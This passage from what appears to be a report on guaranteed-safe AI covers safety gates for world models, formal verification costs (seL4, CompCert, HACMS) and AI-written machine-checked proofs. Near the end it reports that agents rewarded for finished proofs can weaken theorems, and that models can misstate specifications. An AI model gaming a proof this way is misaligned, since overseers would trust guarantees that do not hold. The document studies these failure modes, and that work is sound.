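A gate can also refuse too many safe actions because its world model learned the wrong things. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a world model on camera images and motion data from a simulated ball in a small maze. A block was placed at random in the maze, and only the camera could detect it. The planner and the gate used the model's internal summary of each scene, a list of 192 numbers. Training rewarded the model for predicting its own next summary, and the summary left out the block.

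The gate then cannot distinguish two scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so it must accept an action in both or refuse it in both, even if the action is safe in one and causes a collision in the other. Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar scenes and actions into cells and calculating the *overlap*, the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A gate that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse every unsafe action in the data. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent for the original world model, and 44 to 46 percent for a separate network trained only to recognise danger.

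The researchers ran finer-grained gates than this, using a trained classifier to score each action individually. They set each threshold so that the gate would accept an unsafe action at most 2 percent of the time.

| What the gate sees | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending against a wall | Runs ending against the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
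| World model's summary | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Summary retrained with safety labels | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 19% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact state, from the simulator | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |

With the original summary, the gate prevented most collisions but nearly halved the share of goals reached. The separate safety network removed that loss without changing the planner. Adding safety labels to the world model's training did not help. These results suggest that some of the performance loss in current systems is an engineering fault that better models can fix, though the test used only one maze and one world model.

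The gate refused more safe actions as the limit on accepting unsafe ones got stricter. With the world model's summary, it refused 4 percent of safe actions when it could accept 20 percent of unsafe ones, 30 percent at a limit of 2 percent, and 67 percent at 0.2 percent. The corresponding gate on the separate network refused 28 percent of safe actions at the 0.2 percent limit. A limit of 0.2 percent would still be loose for a dangerous machine.

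These limits are also weaker than a proof. They are averages over all unsafe actions, and the gate that missed the block accepted 15 percent of the collisions the block caused, even though it accepted only about 2 percent of unsafe actions overall. The calibration used random actions rather than the planner's, so the 2 percent limit does not strictly apply to the runs in the table.

### Certificates that remove the run-time check

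Engineers can avoid checking every action if they find a mathematical function that proves the controller safe in advance. The barrier function h is one such certificate, and a neural network can learn it. For systems with random disturbances, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. It proves that a controller will probably reach a target without entering an unsafe region first. The function R must meet four conditions, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

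- R(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- R(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- R(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever R(x) ≤ λ, the expected value of R after the next step is at most R(x) − ε.

R therefore starts at 1 or below and falls on average until the system reaches the target. The probability that such a quantity ever rises to λ is at most 1/λ, so the controller succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Proving a 95 percent chance of success requires a λ of 20.

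Checking the conditions in every state is the difficult part. Verifiers typically divide the state space into small cells and prove the conditions for each. With 100 divisions per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, and one with six has a trillion.

Verification can be hard even with only two variables. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated agent that crossed nine rooms while random noise pushed it about. They could not verify a single controller for the whole route, and that controller sometimes hit walls. They then split the route into three parts and trained a controller for each, with up to four hours of computing per part. The verified success rates were 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, which multiply to a guarantee of only 33 percent for the whole route. The plotted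 routes of these three controllers never touched a wall, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the proof rather than from how the controllers performed.

Newer methods do better on small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) built the conditions into training and then verified controllers at a 95 percent success threshold in all its case studies, including a pendulum with two state variables. Certificates also work well where the world model is a design that engineers wrote. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) used neural networks as certificates for computer hardware and outperformed leading academic and commercial tools on standard designs.

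A partial certificate can reduce how often a shield has to act. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), engineers verify a robot's safety module in advance and record the region where the proof succeeds, and the shield acts only outside it. The robots had no safety violations in any test environment, and the shield rarely overrode them.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

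Each year, researchers compare tools for proving properties of neural networks in a competition called VNN-COMP. The benchmarks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability proof for a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
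| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image-based controller for taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| VGG image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

The tools had to attempt these problems, but a problem's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved it. The large networks are also tested for easier properties. For the vision transformers, a tool must prove that the answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular image changes by at most 1/255. This proof doesn't cover other images, or what happens after a controller acts on the answer. These transformers are the same broad type of network as today's language models, but have only two or three layers because full-sized ones are too hard to verify. For safety or stability over time, the benchmark networks have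 between a few hundred and a few thousand parameters, and the control systems have two to six variables. That is a reasonable estimate of the size at which direct verification of a neural controller is now routine enough to be a benchmark.

AI may help raise these limits. The tool that finished second, vibecheck, was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude Code, which two researchers directed over two months. More capable tools must still be correct, and the competition gives 10 points for a correct answer but deducts 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers, so in borderline cases a network's actual behavior can differ from what was proved.

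A gate that checks a network's outputs is not limited by the network's size, because the difficulty of checking depends on the world model. The F-16 gate never examined the networks that proposed its plans. It checked each plan with a single simulation, which proves safety only if the aircraft behave exactly as modelled. To allow for uncertainty, it would have to compute every state the aircraft might reach, which Mehmood and colleagues describe as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. They did this only for the robots, whose motion is linear and involves 28 variables. The 15-aircraft result therefore lacks the sound over-approximation of reachable states that a guarantee about real aircraft would need.

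### Between the simulator and a real machine

The F-16, hallway and grid experiments used the same equations for the simulated world and the gate's model of it, so the probability of model error, ε, was zero by construction. Tests in such a simulator can expose mistakes in the proof or the code, but a run without accidents doesn't show that the model fits a real machine.

Some likely mismatches are known. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that guarantees derived for continuous time do not automatically hold when a computer samples its sensors at intervals or responds late. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a gate that shares a corrupted camera feed with the planner can fail at the same moment as the planner. The separate safety network in the maze would not prevent this, because it used the same camera.

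These results also don't show how f would change in a larger system. More people, vehicles and machines give the world model more possible outcomes to cover, which raises f, while better sensors and backups lower it. The shields allowed anywhere from 2 to 99 percent of actions, a range too wide to support any general figure for α₀. All of these tasks also had a safety rule that can be stated in one sentence, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, so the experiments did not measure the coverage penalty.

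## The cost record of verified software built by human experts

The controller experiments show little about construction cost, because the tasks were small and the researchers mostly had a world model already. Software provides better evidence. In *formal verification*, people prove that a program has a stated property for all the inputs covered, and a computer checks the proof. A few teams have done this for programs that others then used. People wrote the proofs in the cases below, so the labour figures are out of date, because AI-written proofs have cut that cost sharply since 2025. The cases still show how much a proof has to cover and whether verified programs run more slowly.

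### seL4, an operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine everything else. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presented a general-purpose kernel with a proof of *functional correctness*, which means the code always behaves as its specification requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Its proof had 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

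The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each call does, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code itself. The team proved that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the executable one allows. Most of the work in the first of these proofs went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every call. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash or loop forever.

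Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces access rights, that programs can be kept from reading each other's secrets, and that the machine code matches the C. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, listed the effort for each part:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
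| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving functional correctness | 11 |
| Verifying a faster path for messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Connecting the proof to the machine code | 2 |
| Describing and verifying access-right set-ups | 2 |

These add up to about 31 person-years. The correctness proof and its tools took 20.5 of them, nine times the effort of writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need only 8 person-years, including the proof, because much of the first effort went into research and reusable tools. That estimate is twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of this size. seL4 cost $362 per line, and a repeat would cost $127. The industry's rule of thumb for software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, was $1,000 per line. seL4 therefore cost more than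 ordinary software but less than the high-assurance software some buyers were already paying for.

Reuse also reduced the work needed for later proofs. The proof that programs cannot change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, because the team could work with the short abstract specification instead of the C code. They estimated that proving it directly from the C code would have taken about ten times as long. This supports the view of Dalrymple's group, which expects that developers of guaranteed-safe AI can spread the work of writing a specification over many later uses.

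Even in 2014, the proof assumed that the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were correct. But verification found 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that student projects and work on a second processor type had exposed. Many were simple typing mistakes, some serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### CompCert, a C compiler

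A proof about C code is worth much less if the compiler, the program that translates the code into machine instructions, introduces errors. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* presented CompCert, a C compiler. Its central theorem is that, for every program CompCert accepts, the compiled program behaves in a way the source allows, provided the source never does anything undefined, such as dividing by zero. The compiler can refuse programs without violating the theorem, so, as Leroy points out, a compiler that refused every program would count as verified.

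CompCert contains a small gate. A compiler has to assign a program's many temporary values to a few fast storage slots, and two values in use at the same time can't share a slot. Good methods for assigning the slots are hard to prove correct, so Leroy left the method unverified and wrote a verified checker for its output. If the checker finds a clash, compilation stops.

The verified compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. Its algorithms account for 14 percent of the lines and the correctness proof for 76 percent, or about five lines of proof per line of algorithm, compared with 23 lines of proof per line of code for the seL4 microkernel. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests two reasons for the difference in effort. One is that a compiler's correctness can be stated briefly, while a kernel needs a long specification. The other is that a compiler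 works in separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other. By the same reasoning, a gate for an AI system should take much less effort where the safety rule is short and the surroundings divide into independent parts.

In Leroy's tests, code compiled with CompCert ran 7 percent slower than code compiled with GCC, a standard free compiler, at GCC's first optimisation level, and 12 percent slower than at its second. It ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. According to CompCert's current manual, its code is about 10 percent slower than that of a newer GCC at the first level, and the gap is larger for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic.

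Whether CompCert is competitive depends on the buyer. Aircraft software makers often turn off almost all compiler optimisation to make certification easier, according to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021). Compared with that practice, CompCert offers faster code and more assurance. For less critical devices, CompCert's moderate optimisation is a deterrent, according to the same paper.

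Fisher and colleagues report that an independent team led by the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested various C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in its front end, which had no proof at the time, and in its model of the hardware. In six processor-years of testing, the team found no case in which the verified middle of the compiler produced wrong code.

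### HACMS: attacking verified vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether verified software could keep attackers out of real vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran in three 18-month phases and covered aircraft and cars. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, describe the aircraft in most detail. Researchers developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

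DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a *red team*. They had six weeks for each assessment and all the source code and design documents. They could attack only remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Before the researchers changed anything, the red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

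In the first phase, the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out the memory errors hackers commonly exploit. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- It has no memory errors.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motor controller.

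None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft flies well, and an attacker could still jam the radio. The new version also lacked about a fifth of the original's satellite-guided route following, but this time the red team failed to break in.

Few real systems can be rebuilt completely, so in the second phase the researchers added unverified software. A second computer on the quadcopter ran seL4 with two separate partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including the code for all communication with the ground. The other ran Linux and a camera application, both unverified. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly.

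The red team now also had full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. They could not break in from outside or escape from the partition. In one test, they attacked from inside while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but all flight-critical functions kept working. On the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

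In the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence. Much like a verification gate, it overrides any other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. In the final demonstration, neither malware installed by a maintenance worker nor a camera delivered with malware could make the helicopter leave that area.

Six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that a vehicle is secure, but six weeks had been enough to find serious weaknesses in the original versions. The second phase also suggests that developers can reduce construction cost by verifying the parts that everything else depends on and isolating the rest. But if the flight software had steered by the camera application's output, a false image could still have misled it despite the isolation.

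### Fast programs, expensive proofs

Like controllers verified in advance, these programs have no run-time penalty. In two cases at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the verified software was even faster than the software it replaced.

AWS's authorization engine decides about a billion times a second whether a request may access a customer's data. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years building a verified replacement, which they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what the code must do and an automatic solver does much of the proving. It went into service in 2024 and was three times as fast as the old one.

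This is partly because a proof makes ambitious optimisation less risky. The engine's specification for matching text with wildcards is a few lines long, but running it could take time that grows exponentially with the length of the text. The production version is much faster but needs 220 lines, half of them only for the proof that both versions always give the same result. Byron Cook, a vice-president at AWS, adds in *An unexpected discovery* that fixing bugs during verification often makes code faster too.

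The second case is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that verified code ran 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as previous implementations on Amazon's own processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86 processors. An automatic tool optimised some of the machine-level code far beyond what people would normally write by hand, and the engineers still proved it correct.

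These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the proofs. Both products were new implementations, and a careful rewrite without any proof might also have beaten the old code. They do show that verified software need not be slow. Figures from Fisher and colleagues, with those for seL4, CompCert and the AWS engine, show how much both speed and proof size vary:

| System | Lines of proof per line of code | Speed against unverified software |
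|---|---|---|
| AWS authorization engine | 4, including specification | 3 times as fast |
| CompCert | 5 | Output 7% slower than GCC's first level |
| certiKOS, which runs virtual machines | 9 | Less than 2 times slower on most tests |
| seL4 in 2009 | 23 | Messages take about 10% more processor cycles |
| HMAC, for authenticating messages | 35 | Equal to an old version of OpenSSL |
| RockSalt, which checks untrusted code | 100 | Faster than Google's checker |

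When verified software is slower, Fisher and colleagues attribute this largely to the work of proving it correct. Programmers can speed up a program by adding shorter routes through the code for common cases, called fast paths. Each fast path needs its own proof, so researchers stop adding them when the speed is good enough. seL4's fast path for messages takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a rival's hand-tuned version and 756 for that rival's ordinary C code. Verifying seL4's fast path took an experienced engineer seven months of part-time work.

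### Why so few systems were verified

Few people could write the proofs that verified software requires. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Kleppmann guesses in *Prediction* (2025) that only a few hundred people can write proofs like seL4's, which took about half a person-day per line of code.

Proofs also need repair when the code changes, and the size of the change doesn't reliably predict how much work the repair will take. The seL4 team added a simple system call in a day and adjusted the proof in about a week. Another new feature affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took a person-year. At AWS, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. Chakarov and colleagues reduced the number of fragile proof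 steps from 41 to 4 by relying less on the automatic solver, but this more than tripled the lines of proof in one module.

Verification can also make later changes easier. Cook reports that a formal specification of the index behind Amazon's storage service gave engineers the confidence to update the index every one to two months instead of about once a quarter.

Getting the specification right also takes work. The AWS team ran their engine alongside the old one on live requests and found seven mismatches, all caused by the specification, which for example ignored milliseconds in dates. After fixing these, the team found no differences across 10¹⁵ requests. Most guaranteed-safe AI would have no predecessor to copy. Kleppmann expects specifications to become the main difficulty once AI can write the proofs.

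Most buyers did not pay for bug-free software. Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs to remain too expensive for fields such as web entertainment unless regulators, insurers or liability rules require them. Companies did adopt cheaper tools that prove less, such as Facebook's INFER, which checks each code change in under ten minutes but rules out only a few kinds of error.

Kleppmann adds that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Repeating seL4 would cost an estimated $1.1 million, about $550,000 more than an ordinary kernel. If the developer had to pay for all the damage its bugs caused, and the proof prevented all of it, verification would be worthwhile once the expected damage exceeded about $550,000. If users bore nine-tenths of the damage, the threshold for the developer would rise to about $5.5 million.

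## Experiments with AI-written software proofs

Until 2025, most of the cost of software proofs was the time of a few hundred experts. Language models now write most of the proof text in several large projects, which makes proofs much cheaper to write. The models are less reliable at deciding what a proof should establish.

### How an untrusted model can produce a trusted proof

Rocq, like Lean, is a language for machine-checked proofs. In both, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof and rejects it if any step fails. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a researcher at that company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write Lean proofs in 2025. The agent worked in a loop:

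1. It writes a first version of the proof.
2. It runs Lean, which accepts the proof or returns error messages.
3. It reads the messages and works out what went wrong.
4. It changes the proof and runs Lean again.

Suppose a function takes a number x and two limits. It returns the lower limit if x is below it, the upper limit if x is above it, and otherwise x. The theorem is that the result always lies between the limits. The model splits the proof into these three cases, and Lean reports that the case where the function returns the lower limit still needs a proof that this limit is no higher than the upper one. That can't be proved, because a caller might supply the limits in the wrong order. Lean will accept the proof if the model either changes the function to handle this case or adds the assumption that the limits are in order.

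Kleppmann argues that writing proofs suits language models because invented steps do no harm, since the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. If a model finds a valid proof in 5 percent of independent attempts, it needs 20 attempts on average, and the accepted proof is as sound as an expert's. Ordinary code that is right 5 percent of the time is nearly worthless, because nobody can tell which 5 percent is right. A weak model needs more time and computing, but the proofs that the checker accepts are just as reliable.

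Machine-checking an AI-written proof works only if the model can't change the theorem or assume what it was supposed to prove. When Anthropic had a team of agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that they had proved the statement as it appears in Lean's standard mathematics library. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Ethereum Foundation points out a subtler risk in how Lean translates what people write into a simpler language for its kernel, which checks the proof. A bug in the translation can't make a false theorem pass, but it could cause the kernel to check a valid proof of a different statement from the one intended.

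In 2025 the loop still needed a lot of help. The Galois researcher, who was formalising an old paper about programs that run several tasks at once, had completed about half of the plan in 2,535 lines of Lean, and thought this had taken longer than it would have by hand. Lean caught most of the agent's mistakes, but a few conceptual ones produced no error message, and the agent built on them. In January 2026, *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026) tested a newer model on tasks that require proving that a given Lean program meets a given specification. The conclusion was that language models weren't good at this without special preparation, but this was out of date before the end of the year.

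### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with the verification company Theorem. The team started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used open-source software. Its *fuzz tests* are programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs, from 123 libraries, never crash within set limits, and the work took a few weeks.

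The team kept each test program but replaced "we tried many inputs" with "for every input". For a compiled program P, the theorem is roughly:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P run on x exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

Testing cannot establish this because there are too many possible inputs. At a million inputs a second, a fuzz test could try every three-byte input in 17 seconds, but every eight-byte input would take more than 500,000 years. A proof can cover every input by reasoning about the program's structure. Suppose a loop reads an input of n bytes, one byte at a time, and tracks its position with a counter i. The model proves that i is below n at the first read, and that if i is below n at one read, it is also below n at the next. The loop therefore never reads past the end of the input, whatever the bytes are. A real program has many such loops,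 and they depend on each other.

The proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors, so a compiler error can't invalidate them. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. People will never read most of this text and don't need to, because Rocq's kernel checks it.

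Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET. One bug in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, was a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers often exploit. When Claude fixed a bug before proving a program, the proof covers the fixed version, so users benefit only once they run that version.

The theorem covers only programs that run a single thread, have all their libraries built in and use a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover hardware faults, or parts of a library that the test program never calls. A library that always returned wrong answers could still satisfy the theorem if it never crashed. Claude could not prove some other programs, so the 239 successes don't give a success rate. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the unproved programs.

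A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used in laptops and servers. Experts guided frontier models through the work. The proof covers a single program, but the aim is a reusable method.

Anthropic and Theorem also proved some stronger properties. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and the usual one, CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were all known edge cases.

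### What an AI-written proof costs

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the Rocq that Claude wrote for the project at a billion lines. If all but 180 million of those lines were discarded drafts, Claude wrote between five and six lines for every one it kept. Assuming 15 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per line, as many again for reasoning, and a price of $25 per million tokens, the project would have used roughly 30 billion tokens and cost $750,000, or about $3,100 for each of the 239 programs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion tokens in just under two weeks, which would have cost $150,000 at the same price.

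People's time adds to this. If all 15 of the project's named authors worked on it full time for four weeks at $800 a day each, their time would cost $240,000, or $1,000 per program.

If the program with 18,000 instructions corresponds to about 4,000 lines of C, experts working at seL4's pace of half a person-day per line would need eight person-years, or $1.6 million, to verify it. That comparison is unfair because seL4's proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, while the new proofs show only that programs don't crash.

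| If a no-crash proof takes experts | Expert cost | AI-written proof, including staff |
|---|---|---|
| As much work per line as seL4's | $1,600,000 | $4,100 |
| A tenth as much | $160,000 | $4,100 |
| A hundredth as much | $16,000 | $4,100 |

The token estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. If it were ten times too low, the AI-written proof would cost about $32,000, still a fifth of the expert cost in the middle row. The saving disappears only if the estimate is far too low and no-crash proofs are also very easy for experts. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the computers that check the proofs and of the earlier research the project built on.

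Cheaper proofs can also make verification worthwhile for developers who bear only a small share of the damage from bugs. If users bear nine-tenths of the damage from a library's crashes, and a $4,100 proof would prevent all of it, the developer would save money by paying for the proof once the total expected damage exceeds $41,000. Many widely used libraries could exceed that threshold, especially now that AI makes it easy for attackers to find and exploit bugs.

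### From no crashes to security guarantees

Google DeepMind went further in November 2026 by proving what a program does, not only what it avoids. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the core library of the messaging app Signal. One agent drafted the specifications with human guidance, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

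The proofs show, for example, that an attacker who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft. They are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified machine code of a widely used implementation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines describe the processor and state what Signal should do. There is only one of them for every 250 lines of proof, but a careful reader who covers 100 lines an hour would still need 260 hours to review them.

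lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean, is a smaller example, and someone has attacked it systematically. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a Claude agent ran the library 105 million times in search of failures. It found no memory errors in the application's own code, though Lean prevents most such errors by design, so the proofs deserve only part of the credit. It did find two bugs. One was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and the other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every compiled Lean program relies.

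### Does proof make software faster or slower?

Proofs made ambitious optimisation less risky for AWS's authorization engine, and AI could make much more use of this. Let f be a slow, trusted version of a program and g a faster one. If an agent proves that

f(x) = g(x) for every input x,

then the owner can replace f with g without reading g. An agent could write hundreds of candidates and keep the fastest one that it can prove equivalent. With tests alone, the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is that one passes the tests but fails on some other input.

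AI-written software proofs have worked in at least one case. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Category Labs, which has verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain, finds that verification often leads to simpler designs and sometimes to faster ones.

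The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed one user's verification tasks after working alone for a few hours. But the user also found that agents that must verify their work tend to write slower code, or code that neglects practical needs missing from the specification. He suspects that they choose simple code because it is easier to verify, and that their training data contains hardly any practical verified software.

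The two observations are consistent because the agents had different tasks. An agent that has to write and prove a new program has a reason to keep it simple. Harmonic's agent already had a program to match, so speed was an explicit goal. The performance penalty of verified software may therefore depend on whether the owner asks for speed as well as a proof.

Verification could also speed up development. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) argues that once AI can write programs very quickly, further time savings have to come from checking their correctness faster. Suppose a feature takes ten hours to write and five to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the total is still 5.5 hours, because someone has to read the code. If the reviewer could instead check a specification in one hour, the total would be 1.5 hours. The argument fails if reviewing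 the specification takes as long as reviewing the code.

### Correct proofs of the wrong property

A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this doesn't show whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification is what people wanted. Their firm, Runtime Verification, has a financial interest in the question because it sells verification services, but benchmarks support the concern.

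Their clearest example comes from FaithformBench, a benchmark that gives AI systems deliberately false mathematical steps to translate into Lean. One step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51." The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. One system wrote the theorem with x as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. "If A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the false step became a theorem with a valid proof. Ciliberto's group guards against the same problem in its travel contracts by requiring the agent to show that at least one outcome exists.

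The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that

each item in the output is no larger than the next.

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes one line. The developer also has to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Taken alone, lean-zip's main theorem has a similar gap. A program that returned its data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy the theorem without saving any space.

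Models make such mistakes often. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which frontier models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they matched the code only about 46 percent of the time. When asked to describe the program Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper about the method Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another test, 89.5 percent of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful.

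Rewarding an agent for finishing the proof can make this worse, because the agent then gains from weakening the theorem. In the example of the function with two limits, adding an assumption about their order is a legitimate fix if every caller satisfies it. Otherwise, the assumption hides the bug that the proof should have exposed.

Human experts have the same difficulty with what lies outside a proof. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* reported flaws in libcrux, a cryptographic library that its maker advertised as formally verified. A later update added a flaw that attackers could use to stop the software from working. Keles, who is very optimistic about verification, writes that the phrase "formally verified" does not give him much confidence in a system, because people use it to mean so many different things.

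### Ways to get the specification right

One response is to prove properties that take little work to specify. Nobody wants a library that crashes or lets attackers read its memory, so the no-crash theorem can be the same for all 239 programs. Anthropic and Theorem also took the details from existing fuzz tests. But proving these properties doesn't establish that the software does its job.

Developers can also derive the specification from an existing program. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. A model then writes both the translation and its proof. The same idea works for faster versions of a program and many new features, because most of the old behaviour must stay the same. But the old program's mistakes become part of the specification, and entirely new software has no earlier program to derive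 one from.

Developers can check whether a formal model matches the real program by running both on the same inputs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A different agent then had to approve the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 percent of CPython. The project also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Testing can't prove that a copy is exact, but it would quickly have shown that the Etcd description was unrelated to its program.

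Checking a specification against a person's intentions is harder, because a computer can't run intentions. But people can usually judge examples even if they can't read logic. For the sorting function, a developer can confirm that 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3, and that an empty list would be wrong. The weak specification accepts both outputs and the stronger one accepts only the first, so the second example shows that the weak one is inadequate. An AI system could generate many such input-output pairs and ask the developer only about those on which two plausible specifications disagree.

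Examples still reveal only the gaps that a person or program checks for. Having another model review the specification also helps only partly. In one study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models. At that rate, if 10 percent of a company's specifications were faulty, 2.5 percent would remain faulty after the review. That might be acceptable for a photo app but not for a bank's payment system, where people would have to review the specification themselves, as they did for Signal.

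### Software as an early domain

Software has an advantage over most other domains for guaranteed-safe AI because people designed the environment it runs in. A processor's manufacturer defines what each instruction does, and engineers can write those definitions into a world model almost exactly. The model still omits faulty hardware, but it doesn't have to predict weather, wear or human behaviour. Developers can also reuse one model of a processor for every program that runs on it.

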